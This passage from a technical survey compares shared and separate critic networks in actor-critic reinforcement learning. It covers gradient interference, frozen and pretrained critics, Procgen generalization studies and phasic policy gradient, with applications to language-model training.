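Earlier evidence for the proposed damage comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. Fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing trains only a new output head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on images like those in the training set (85.1% vs. 82.9%), but lower average accuracy on ten test sets of different kinds of images, such as paintings when the training images were sketches (59.3% vs. 66.2%).

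Their explanation starts from a linear model $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. For one input with target $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(f(x) - y)\, v\, x^\top.$$

The update changes the features of inputs that overlap with the training data but not those of inputs perpendicular to it. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer fits the unchanged ones.

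As a small example of the effect, suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$ and pretraining has produced exactly that feature. Every training input is $(1, 0)$ with target 1, the new head starts at 0, and training takes very small steps.

| Weights that training can change | Final feature | Final head | Prediction for $(1,0)$ | Prediction for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
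| Head and feature | $1.27\,x_1 + x_2$ | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but training everything together distorts a feature that was already correct. Initializing the head at zero only delays the distortion, which builds up as the head grows.

Stopping early did not solve the problem in the image experiments. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Training the head first on frozen features, then fine-tuning the whole network, gave the best average accuracy on both the original kind of image (85.7%) and the shifted kind (68.9%). On one animal dataset, this method moved the features only about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

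These results concern the new head's accuracy on its own task. In an actor-critic model, the concern is the policy head, which was already using the features. In the example above, an existing head that reads the feature would now receive 1.27 instead of 1 for the training input, and the same value as before for $(0,1)$. Policy training could correct the change for the training input because it samples inputs like that one.

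Real networks separate inputs less cleanly. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images by an average distance of 0.0167, almost as far as the 0.0188 for familiar images. If language models behave the same way, a value loss would also change hidden states on prompts that reinforcement learning never samples, where no reward would correct the policy. This is an inference from image models, and nobody has tested it with a value head.

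Training the value head on a frozen backbone before letting its gradient reach the backbone takes fewer resources than training a separate critic, but it only reduces the risk to the policy, whereas separate weights remove it. This warm-up would remove much of the error that comes from the head being new, but some error is due to chance. If a policy solves a problem half the time, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5 on every response. These errors cancel on average, but they generally don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, and the remainder still changes the backbone. The correct values also change as the policy improves, so the value head can develop new errors after the warm-up.

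### Pretrained and frozen critics

A separate critic can still mislead the policy through bad advantages, so its starting point matters. The reward model used by Stiennon and colleagues scored only complete summaries, so it had no direct training in judging unfinished ones. Critic pretraining addresses this gap by having the initial policy write responses and training the critic to predict their rewards from every point in the text before the policy starts to change.

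VAPO, a 2025 method for training models on long reasoning problems, starts with a pretrained critic and keeps training it alongside the policy, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. Pretraining the critic can take little compute. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), it took about half a GPU-hour for a 3-billion-parameter mathematics model and about 50 GPU-hours for a 4-billion-parameter model that works in a computer terminal, because each of the terminal model's attempts is much longer.

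Pretraining an entire critic requires separate weights, because pretraining it in a shared network would change the policy before reinforcement learning began. Other recent improvements to critics don't require separate weights. With $\gamma = 1$ and a fixed $\lambda$ below 1, GAE gives the final reward a weight of about $\lambda^T$ in the advantage of a token $T$ steps earlier. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 48-token summary receives about 9% of the final reward directly. Over 1,000 tokens, the share is effectively zero, and the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's intermediate predictions.

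VC-PPO, a related 2025 method, separates the two uses of $\lambda$. The critic can then learn from the observed return, with $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's advantages use a lower value. VAPO also adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $H$:

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

For long responses, this keeps the final reward's weight at roughly $e^{-1/\alpha}$ or more, regardless of length. Both changes would work equally well in a shared network, so any gains from them are not evidence for a separate critic.

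Huang and colleagues go further and stop training the critic once the policy starts to learn. Their method, DVPO, first trains a value model on responses from many language models and quality scores for those responses. It then uses the frozen value model's token-level estimates to train the policy. The value model also takes sample answers from the policy as input, which show how that policy tends to behave.

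With Mistral-7B-Instruct, DVPO scored 24.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 19.4 for PPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DVPO scored 39.2 and PPO scored 36.3. The scores were nearly equal for a model that started from Llama-3-8B-Base, at 11.8 for DVPO and 11.7 for PPO. DVPO also used 30–40% less GPU memory than existing methods, since only the policy needs gradients and optimizer state during reinforcement learning.

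The theoretical case for a frozen critic is weaker than the evidence from these scores. Huang and colleagues argue that a critic trained on a fixed reward model gains no information beyond the original preference data. But the true values depend on the current policy, since a strong policy can recover from a poor opening that a weak one cannot. Their proof assumes that the frozen model stays accurate for the current policy, which is the point in dispute. They acknowledge that the frozen model's guidance may fail when the policy changes a lot.

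They also compared the frozen value model with the critic that PPO had trained. On held-out data from the same collection, the frozen model's accuracy was 68.1% for Llama and 64.5% for Mistral, while PPO's critic reached 60.6% and 57.6%. This test favours the frozen model because it had trained on responses from many sources, while PPO's critic had learned to predict rewards for one policy's responses. Both value models had their own weights, so the comparison tests how to train a separate critic, not whether the critic should be separate.

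Separation also lets the critic read information that the policy must not see. Venkatraman and colleagues gave critics the correct answer, or other responses to the same question along with their rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, this does not bias the policy gradient if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A correct answer written in advance meets that condition, but feedback on the finished response does not.

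Such a critic cannot share a single pass through the backbone with the policy, because the answer would then appear in the policy's input. The policy and critic could still share weights if they ran in separate passes, as adapters on one frozen base do. Venkatraman and colleagues also suggest future work on generative critics, which would generate their own written reasoning before predicting a value.

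### Critics that fail without interference

Separate weights protect the policy, but value prediction remains difficult. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a critic's predictions rose and fell with the true chance of success as a response progressed. It estimated that chance at several points in each response with restart-and-average sampling. Guessing the direction of change would be right about half the time, and the critic's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 45.9% during PPO training.

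In one response, the policy followed a correct step with a false claim about an equation's only solution. The estimated chance of success dropped by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Wang and colleagues then held the policy fixed and trained only critics, using Qwen3-8B-Base. A standard critic was right 50.5% of the time when trained with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy, a loss designed for predicting probabilities. Because the policy was fixed, neither interference nor a changing policy can explain the low accuracy. The result agrees with the nearly flat value predictions that Li and colleagues found in a separate critic.

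Their own method, TPPO, changes how the critic forms its predictions. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{logit}\,V(s_{t+1}) - \text{logit}\,V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)},$$

where $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token raises the predicted chance of success if the policy writes it more often in responses that succeed than in responses that fail. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability.

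With the policy fixed, this raised directional accuracy only to 52.7%. In full training, however, TPPO beat PPO on mathematical reasoning by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. A two-point increase in directional accuracy seems too small to explain these gains, so other changes in the critic's predictions probably contributed.

A critic may reduce noise in the policy gradient if it can distinguish easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot follow a solution from step to step.

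A more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues trained critics for mathematics with and without access to the reference solution. After 100 training steps, the critic with access explained 97% of the variance in returns at the last token, compared with 53% for the ordinary one. Yet the resulting policies' average scores on five benchmarks differed by no more than 0.3 points. By the last token there are no decisions left to improve, and near the start of a response the two critics were almost equally accurate.

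Venkatraman and colleagues saw clearer gains from giving the critic extra information, which improved the policy in all four of their comparisons, with two or three training runs per method. The largest gain came in a Sudoku task where the policy filled in one cell per turn. Judging an early move in this task requires knowing whether the grid can still be completed, and the critic had access to the solution. On a program-prediction task, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than GRPO's group average, so a separate critic can be less useful than none. Their other method, TETHER, combines the critic's baseline with the group average and gives the critic more weight when it predicts returns well.

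### Doing without a critic

Critic-free training avoids interference but loses the noise reduction a critic provides. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better choice depended on how many responses went into each policy update.

Their explanation compares each method's estimated policy gradient with the true one. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between them is approximately

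$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the true gradient and the method's average gradient, and $\nu$ measures the noise around that average. Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the result above $c$. A critic reduces $\nu$, but relying on its inaccurate intermediate predictions also reduces $c$.

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 400$, while GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}600$. With 100 responses, the expected cosines are 0.36 for PPO and 0.24 for GRPO. With 10,000, they are 0.78 and 0.93. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 1,700 responses. Wei and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured cosines for small networks on simulated control tasks, but they did not test it this way in language models.

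The language model results broadly followed the same pattern. The table gives average test scores for Qwen2.5-3B Base on mathematics and for Qwen3.5-4B on terminal tasks of up to 65,536 tokens. With a smaller $\alpha$, PPO relies more on the critic's intermediate predictions.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
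| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches, by a larger margin on the terminal tasks than on mathematics. With large batches, GRPO matched the versions of PPO that relied less on the critic and beat the one that relied on it most. The mathematics scores are averages of three training runs, but each terminal score comes from a single run, so differences of a few points between terminal scores could be partly due to chance. The terminal critics also had access to the grading tests and the target state, and only the mathematics experiments tested how much such information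 mattered.

Accounting for compute also changes the comparison. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. That estimate excludes 50 hours of critic pretraining, but even with those hours included, PPO used less than half as much GPU time as GRPO. With 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less computation.

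A critic is therefore most useful when each response takes a lot of compute and a developer can use only small batches, which is also when a second full-size model is hardest to accommodate. The compute counted for PPO in these experiments includes training a separate critic. A critic that shared the policy's backbone and forward pass would use less compute and could remain worthwhile at larger batch sizes, if sharing did not make the policy worse.

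## The claim that policy and critic need different representations

Gradient projection, smaller value coefficients and critic warm-up are all meant to reduce interference by changing the training steps. A stronger claim is that the policy and critic need different information from the same input, so no shared backbone suits both, however carefully a developer combines their gradients. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now partly explains interference this way. Most of the evidence comes from small vision networks that learned video games from scratch. It supports the narrower claim that value prediction can harm a policy when it encourages the network to memorize particular training levels.

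### Same action, different value

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) illustrates the claim with Ninja, a game from Procgen. Procgen is a suite of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Two Ninja levels open with the same arrangement of player, bombs and platform against different backgrounds. The best action in both is to move right, but a trained PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With 10 points for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.999, the two opening positions are worth 9.76 and 9.51.

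The agent sees only part of the level, so it can't tell from the visible layout how much of the level remains. A critic can still fit its targets by learning that a black background goes with a short level. If the policy uses the same features, it may learn to depend on the background too, and then act badly in new levels.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this memorization. When they trained a PPO agent on 200 levels, its predicted value rose almost linearly as the agent moved through a Ninja level, which requires knowing the level's length. An agent trained on 10,000 levels generalized better and showed no such trend. Across six training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels, agents with higher test scores also had higher value losses. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate value prediction harms the policy, because a larger training set would make values harder to memorize and improve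 the policy even if value accuracy had no effect on the policy.

### DAAC and IDAAC

Separating the networks stops the value loss from reaching the policy, but it also removes a useful training signal. An agent that learns from pixels has to learn to recognize objects, and the policy gradient alone is sparse and noisy. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the policy network a different auxiliary task. In their Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), the critic has its own network, and the policy network has an extra head that predicts the advantage of an action. The policy network maximizes

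$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) + c_2 S[\pi_\theta] - \alpha_a\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[(A_\theta(s_t, a_t) - \hat{A}_t)^2\big],$$

where the target $\hat{A}_t$ comes from the separate critic and $\alpha_a$ is the weight of the auxiliary loss. The advantage compares actions within one state, so it should depend less than the value does on how many steps remain.

Invariant DAAC (IDAAC) adds a small discriminator network that takes the policy's features for two observations from one episode and predicts which came first. Training pushes the policy's backbone towards features for which the discriminator gives both orders equal probability, which discourages features that reveal progress through the level.

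Raileanu and Fergus trained each agent on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested it on the full range of levels. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC scored 162.3 on the test and IDAAC 163.7. The best competing method, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), scored 152.2. It trains policy and value features in alternating phases. On the training levels, PPG scored 144.5 and IDAAC 132.2, so the advantage of DAAC and IDAAC over PPG was specific to generalization. The gains over PPO varied widely between games. IDAAC scored 18.5 to PPO's 3.7 in BigFish and 23.3 to 5.2 in Plunder, but the two were about equal in Maze and CaveFlyer.

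DAAC also did better than two other variants on the four games that Raileanu and Fergus highlight. One variant kept separate networks but had the policy's extra head predict values instead of advantages. The other added an advantage head to a single shared network. The first variant is more informative about the cause because it differed from DAAC only in the auxiliary target. Its lower test scores suggest that the content of the value target can harm generalization. But values and advantages also differ in scale, so the size of the auxiliary gradient may have contributed. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical explanation for why predicting advantages helps.

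*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still uses the Ninja argument to justify choosing DAAC. DAAC's auxiliary loss is less relevant for a language model, since a pretrained policy doesn't need it to learn to process text.

### What separate networks encode

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured the information in the policy's and critic's features using mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The table shows how four such measures changed when PPO agents on Procgen had separate networks instead of a shared one. In the table, $Z$ is the features that a backbone computes from an observation, $Z'$ the features one step later, $L$ the training level, $V$ the return that followed and $A$ the action.

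| Measure | A high value makes it possible to | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | identify the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | predict the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | infer the action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | tell consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features contained less information about the level, and the critic's contained more. Garcin and colleagues connect the first measure to generalization with a bound. If returns lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ and there are $n$ training levels, then

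$$\text{return on training levels} - \text{return on all levels} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's features. If those features contain no information about the level, the policy cannot do better on training levels than on levels in general. With 200 levels, features that identify every level perfectly contain $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats of information, and the bound is 23% of the range of returns. Cutting the level information by 20% lowers the bound by only about 11%. The bound is also just an upper limit, since a policy head can ignore level information that the features contain.

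### The assembly-line example

Garcin and colleagues use an imaginary assembly line to explain why the features diverge. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Correct decisions earn a reward, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Levels differ in the number and kinds of parts. Suppose each correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting.

| Parts left | Current part | Best action | Value under the best policy |
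|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Accept | 3 |
| 3 | Defective | Reject | 3 |
| 2 | Good | Accept | 2 |
| 2 | Defective | Reject | 2 |

The best action depends only on the current part, and the value depends only on the number of parts left. Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that permits the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct internal states. The actor's optimal representation has two states, good and defective, while the critic's has one state for each possible value. An agent limited to the critic's states could not tell a good part from a defective one, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

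The example also explains the large changes in the last row of the measurements. Whether one part is defective gives no information about the next part, so the actor's successive states are unrelated. The number of parts left, however, determines how many will be left at the next step.

The conflict arises only if the representation must use as few states as possible. Otherwise, the backbone could store both the number of parts left and whether the current part is defective, and each head could read the one it needs. Garcin and colleagues accordingly assume a backbone of finite capacity when they argue that sharing can prevent the best policy.

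### Capacity, training schedule and objective

Garcin and colleagues varied the model size from 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters and found that decoupled PPO outperformed a shared model with four times as many parameters. Extra weights therefore do not explain the advantage of separate networks. The result also counts against a lack of capacity as the main problem with sharing, since a larger shared network should then have caught up. Memorization fits the result better, because a larger network can also memorize more.

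Decoupled PPO also followed a different training schedule. It made one pass over each batch for the actor and nine for the critic, while shared PPO made three for both. With fewer passes, the actor has less opportunity to memorize levels, so the schedule may explain part of the 20% fall in level information. The schedule requires separate networks, which is a practical advantage of separation, but it doesn't show that the two objectives need different features. Separation also didn't always reduce level information. In PPG, the actor's features retained 75.5% of the available level information with separation and 70.0% without it.

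*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) provides better evidence that the objective shapes the features. It compares two small networks trained to navigate a maze, identical except for their output heads. One was trained with PPO and the other with DQN, which learns action values. DQN's features were similar for positions that have the same value because of the maze's symmetry, while PPO's were similar for positions with the same best action. A third algorithm learned values but, like PPO, used data collected by its current policy. Its features resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference came mainly from the objective rather than from how the agents collected data.

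In that experiment, PPO's policy and critic shared an encoder whose features mostly served the policy. The agent solved the maze, but its critic predicted values less accurately than DQN did. So even if the policy and critic need different representations, that doesn't determine which objective will do worse in a shared network. Features trained on values also don't always generalize worse. When Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game and then another, the earlier training clearly helped DQN in four of six pairings and PPO in only one. However, these averages came from three runs, and the algorithms differ in other ways.

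### A separate critic still influences the data

One of Garcin and colleagues' measurements seems to contradict the idea that a policy has no use for value information. Separating the networks increased the value information in the actor's features by 37%, even though no value gradient reached them. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways the critic could still affect the actor through the advantages. The advantages might lead the policy to states whose observations contain more value information, or they might train the actor's network to extract more of it from the same observations.

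To distinguish between these explanations, they divided the value information in the features by the value information in the raw observations $O$:

$$C = \min\left(\frac{I(Z_A;V)}{I(O;V)},\, 1\right).$$

This ratio was 89.3% for shared PPO and 90.1% for decoupled PPO, which is not a significant difference. The observations themselves contained more value information after decoupling, so the result suggests a change in the data rather than a transfer of knowledge. However, the ratio was already close to its maximum, so a transfer would be hard to detect.

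A better policy would also visit different states for reasons unrelated to the critic's influence. Garcin and colleagues have more direct evidence from experiments that changed only the critic's training. They trained the critic with an added objective called MICo, which arranges features so that distances between them reflect differences in value. In most cases, the observations that the policy collected then contained more information about value. This change generally came with worse performance, even when the critic's predictions improved.

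The same experiments suggest that a separate critic can affect more than the data. When MICo was applied to the critic of decoupled PPO, the share of level information that the actor's features retained rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, even though the policy doesn't choose which levels it plays and the level information in the observations hardly changed. The test that found no sign of knowledge transfer covered only value information, so it doesn't rule out a transfer of level information.

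In language model training, a separate critic could likewise influence the data the policy learns from, because its advantage estimates determine which kinds of responses become more common in later batches.

### Value information that generalizes

Training the actor's features on values hurt shared PPO but helped PPG, which does much more of this training. Garcin and colleagues attribute the difference to data diversity. In their experiments, PPG collected data over 32 rounds of policy training before each round of value training, so its value batches were 32 times as large as PPO's.

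They split the value information in a set of features into two parts:

$$I(Z;V) = \underbrace{I(Z;V \mid L)}_{\text{holds within levels}} + \underbrace{I(Z;L) - I(Z;L \mid V)}_{\text{specific to levels}}.$$

Only the second part adds to level information, and therefore to the bound on the generalization gap. Garcin and colleagues varied the batch size and found that the actor's level information increased mainly because of the additional value updates. Performance and value information improved only when the batches were large and diverse. Other auxiliary tasks followed a similar pattern. Predicting how the game would change from step to step helped PPG and a related method with large batches, but not PPO. Altering the training images, which makes any batch more diverse, helped all three.

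Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor benefits from features that hold across levels, regardless of what those features predict. If they are right, training a shared backbone on varied data matters more than keeping value information out of it. That would weaken the claim that the two objectives are incompatible.

*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) kept a shared backbone on Procgen and gave only the critic access to the level's identity. The most successful version, which had a separate value head for each of the 200 training levels, raised the normalized return on unseen levels by 40.8% compared with a single value head. The policy and critic can therefore need different information and still share a backbone.

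They attribute the gain to more accurate advantage estimates. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish two levels. In the easy one, the two actions earn 1 and 0.9, and in the hard one they earn 0.2 and 0. Once the policy usually chooses the better action, the critic predicts about 0.6 for both levels. The worse action in the easy level then has an advantage of +0.3 and the better action in the hard level has an advantage of −0.4, so both have the wrong sign. These errors average out in the expected gradient, but they can make individual updates push the policy in the wrong direction.

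Reduced memorization in the backbone could also explain part of the Procgen gain, since the separate heads can store the differences between levels instead. But Liu and colleagues also found large gains in BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot crosses rough terrain and the actor and critic had separate networks. Using one value head per terrain raised the return on unseen terrain from 90.7 to 190.4. Making the critic about five times larger did not produce this gain, and also telling the actor which terrain it was on caused returns to collapse.

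A language model's critic takes the prompt as input, so it can distinguish prompts without an index. GRPO's baseline is already specific to each prompt.

### Sharing only the early layers

If the policy and critic need different features mainly in the later layers, a developer could have them share the early ones. *Analyzing the Sensitivity to Policy-Value Decoupling in Deep Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Nafi, Ali and Hsu, 2024) compared four degrees of separation in a network with 15 convolutional layers, testing all four on Procgen with five training runs per game.

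| Design | Shared layers | Total layers | GPU-hours per run | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 15 | 15 | 3–4 | 2.5–3 GB |
| Late separation | 10 | 20 | 3–5 | 2.5–3 GB |
| Early separation | 5 | 25 | 3–5 | 2.5–3 GB |
| Full separation | 0 | 30 | 5–10 | 4–5 GB |

Late separation had the best interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to limit the influence of extreme scores. Full separation had a slightly higher ordinary mean. Late separation also did best on Crafter, a survival game with many goals.

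Early separation did worse than late separation, although it gave the policy and critic more layers of their own. If value gradients only harmed the policy, less sharing should have helped. Nafi and colleagues suggest that the policy's additional separate layers received too little of the useful signal from the value loss. They tried adding an advantage head and optimizing the two objectives in separate phases, but neither helped consistently.

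The exception was Plunder, where only full separation worked. The game shows a countdown timer, which is an obvious clue to the remaining return, while the policy mostly needs to identify and shoot enemy ships. Maps of the image regions that most affected each network's output suggested that the late-separation policy relied heavily on the whole timer. This fits the idea that a strong value cue can distract a policy, but the evidence comes from one game. Full separation also added an advantage head and used a different training schedule, so the amount of sharing was not the only difference.

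These networks had to learn edges and shapes from scratch, and a value loss can help with that. The results therefore give little guidance on where to divide a pretrained transformer.

### What "level-specific" would mean for a prompt

The closest equivalent to a game level in language model training is a prompt. Moving right is a good opening action in every Ninja level, but a language model's hidden states must contain detailed information about the particular prompt for the policy to answer it. $I(Z_A;L)$ would therefore be high in any competent model, with or without a value loss, and would not be a useful measure of overfitting.

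The critic's task also differs in language model training, which usually has no discounting, so a response's length affects its value mainly through the drift penalty and any limit on length. The value of a prompt is mostly the policy's chance of success. A critic could estimate this from the problem's difficulty, which should generalize to new prompts. It could also memorize past results for individual prompts, or learn that certain formatting comes from an easy dataset. The formatting would then play the same role as the black background in Ninja. This would harm the policy only if its choice of tokens came to depend on the formatting.

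The value is irrelevant to the best action in the assembly-line example, but in a long mathematical solution, information that an approach is unlikely to succeed could help the policy switch to another. Some of the information the critic needs would then also be useful to the policy.

The bound also depends on the number of training examples. If it applied to prompts, its largest possible value would fall from 23% of the range of returns with 200 prompts to about 4% with 10,000. It would cover only new prompts drawn from the same source as the training prompts.

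Halvagal and colleagues offer some evidence that a large pretrained model can represent both kinds of information at once. They described a maze in text to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and compared its hidden states for different positions. Positions with the same best action had similar hidden states under all six ways of describing the maze. Positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetry also had similar hidden states when the description was a tree diagram, but not when it was a shuffled list of connections. The experiment used only one model, and because it involved no reinforcement learning, it doesn't show whether both structures would remain intact under a value loss.

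*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* finds that value information can be recovered from a policy's internal states, which also suggests that the representational needs of the policy and critic are compatible. Together, these results make the capacity argument unconvincing for large language models. However, the policy and value gradients can still interfere even when the backbone has room for both kinds of information.

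One could test the memorization argument directly by training language models with shared and separate critics under two conditions, one with a few hundred prompts repeated many times and the other with many thousands of prompts seen once. If value prediction harms the policy by rewarding memorization, the shared model's disadvantage on new prompts should be larger with the small, repeated set. A similar disadvantage in both conditions would suggest another form of interference.

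## Phasic training: sharing value features without constant interference

A value loss can give a policy useful features but can also disturb it. Phasic training is meant to keep the features and limit the disturbance by letting value gradients change the policy's backbone only during separate phases, and by penalizing changes to the policy's outputs during those phases.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced PPG, the best-known version of phasic training, and found that it learned Procgen games much faster than PPO. Nobody appears to have published a full version for a language model, so most of the evidence comes from small vision networks.

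### How the phases work

PPG trains two networks. The policy network has an auxiliary value head that shares every layer except the last with the policy. A separate critic network predicts the values used to compute the advantages, so the auxiliary head serves only to train the backbone's features.

Each cycle starts with a policy phase. The agent plays 256 steps in each of 256 parallel games, then PPO makes one pass over those steps to update the policy. The critic also makes one pass but updates only its own weights, so no value gradient reaches the policy network. The algorithm saves every state with its value target. After 32 rounds of this process, the buffer holds about 2.1 million states.

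The auxiliary phase begins by recording the policy's action probabilities at every buffered state. PPG then makes six passes over the buffer, training the policy network to minimize

$$L^{\text{joint}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta(s) - V^{\text{targ}})^2\big] + \beta_{\text{clone}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the auxiliary head's prediction, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy from the start of the phase, and $\beta_{\text{clone}}$ is 1. The value targets stay fixed. The separate critic also trains on the buffer, which PPG then empties before starting the next policy phase. A run of 100 million steps contains about 48 cycles.

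The auxiliary phases are infrequent but long. With the published settings, the backbone takes 256 policy steps and 3,072 auxiliary steps per cycle, a ratio of 1 to 12. PPG's success therefore suggests that value gradients don't always harm a policy, and that the harm depends on when they are applied and what constrains them.

### What the KL term protects

The KL term is the average divergence between the old and new action probabilities at the buffered states. It compares whole distributions, including actions the agent did not take, so it protects the policy more broadly than PCGrad does.

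The term is a penalty, not a hard limit. At the start of the phase the old and new policies are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and the first update is a pure value step. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\beta_{\text{clone}}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the action probabilities at buffered states respond to changes in the weights. Changes that leave those probabilities alone cost nothing. Other changes can still happen if they reduce the value loss by more than they add to the penalty.

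The KL term does not protect hidden states, because the auxiliary phase is meant to change them. It also does not protect outputs at states outside the buffer, because it is computed only on buffer states. In the earlier two-token example, a value step moved the hidden state from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.5)$ and cut the first token's probability from 73.1% to 62.2%. Suppose training also changes the second token's output vector from $(0,1)$ to $(0,0)$. The token scores return to 1 and 0, the first token's probability returns to 73.1%, and the KL divergence at this state is zero. But for an input outside the buffer whose hidden state is still $(0,1)$, the first token's probability rises from 26.9% to 50%.

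In language model training, the buffer would contain only the training prompts and the responses to them. But the KL term can be computed without rewards, so a developer could also apply it to ordinary text outside the training task.

### Gains on Procgen and where they come from

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPG with a PPO baseline that had a near-optimal value coefficient and number of passes. Over three runs on each of 16 games, PPG learned substantially faster in nearly every game. They add in the conference version (2021) that agents were trained and tested on the full range of levels, so these experiments measured speed of learning rather than generalization to new levels.

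*Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* measured generalization using 200 training levels and 10 runs per game. With PPO's score set to 100, PPG scored 136.7 on the training levels and 160.3 on new ones. Switching from PPO to PPG raised the return on new levels from 3.4 to 16.4 in BigFish and from 5.0 to 13.7 in Plunder. The return stayed at 5.3 in Maze and fell from 9.2 to 7.6 in Miner.

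Separate networks do not explain the gain. In an appendix, Cobbe and colleagues compared shared and fully separate networks in PPO and concluded that sharing was critical on Procgen. They suggest this is because the agent has to learn from images, and note that sharing is often unnecessary when the input is simpler. A pretrained language model probably benefits less from value features.

PPG also allows different amounts of training for the policy and the critic. PPO did best with three passes over each batch, but in PPG a single policy pass was almost always optimal or close to it. Cobbe and colleagues infer that PPO's extra passes helped by training the value function, not the policy. *S3AC* uses a similar imbalance for its language model critic.

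More auxiliary passes generally improved performance, but the benefit tapered off at around six. These passes train both the policy's features and the separate critic, so Cobbe and colleagues tried moving the critic's extra training into the policy phase. This version did almost as well, so the timing of that training mattered little. They judge that on Procgen the shared features mattered more than the critic's accuracy.

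### Frequency or diversity

Cobbe and colleagues varied the spacing between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 policy iterations and found that performance suffered when the phases came too often. They suggested that this happens because each auxiliary phase interferes with policy learning.

However, the spacing also determines how much data each phase uses. With 2 iterations between phases, the buffer holds about 131,000 states instead of 2.1 million. Total auxiliary training does not change, because each state still gets six passes. The reference policy in the KL term also resets more often, about 760 times in a full run instead of 48. After each reset, the KL term no longer penalizes earlier drift, so small changes can accumulate.

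*PPG Reloaded* (2023) tested these design choices on all 16 games. It matched PPG's performance with frequent auxiliary phases and little reuse of value data, as long as the data stayed diverse and the constraint on the policy stayed equally strong. It also reduced PPG's computation to about PPO's level while keeping the high performance. Long gaps between phases are therefore an optional way to collect diverse data. Garcin and colleagues similarly found that value training helped the actor only with large, diverse batches.

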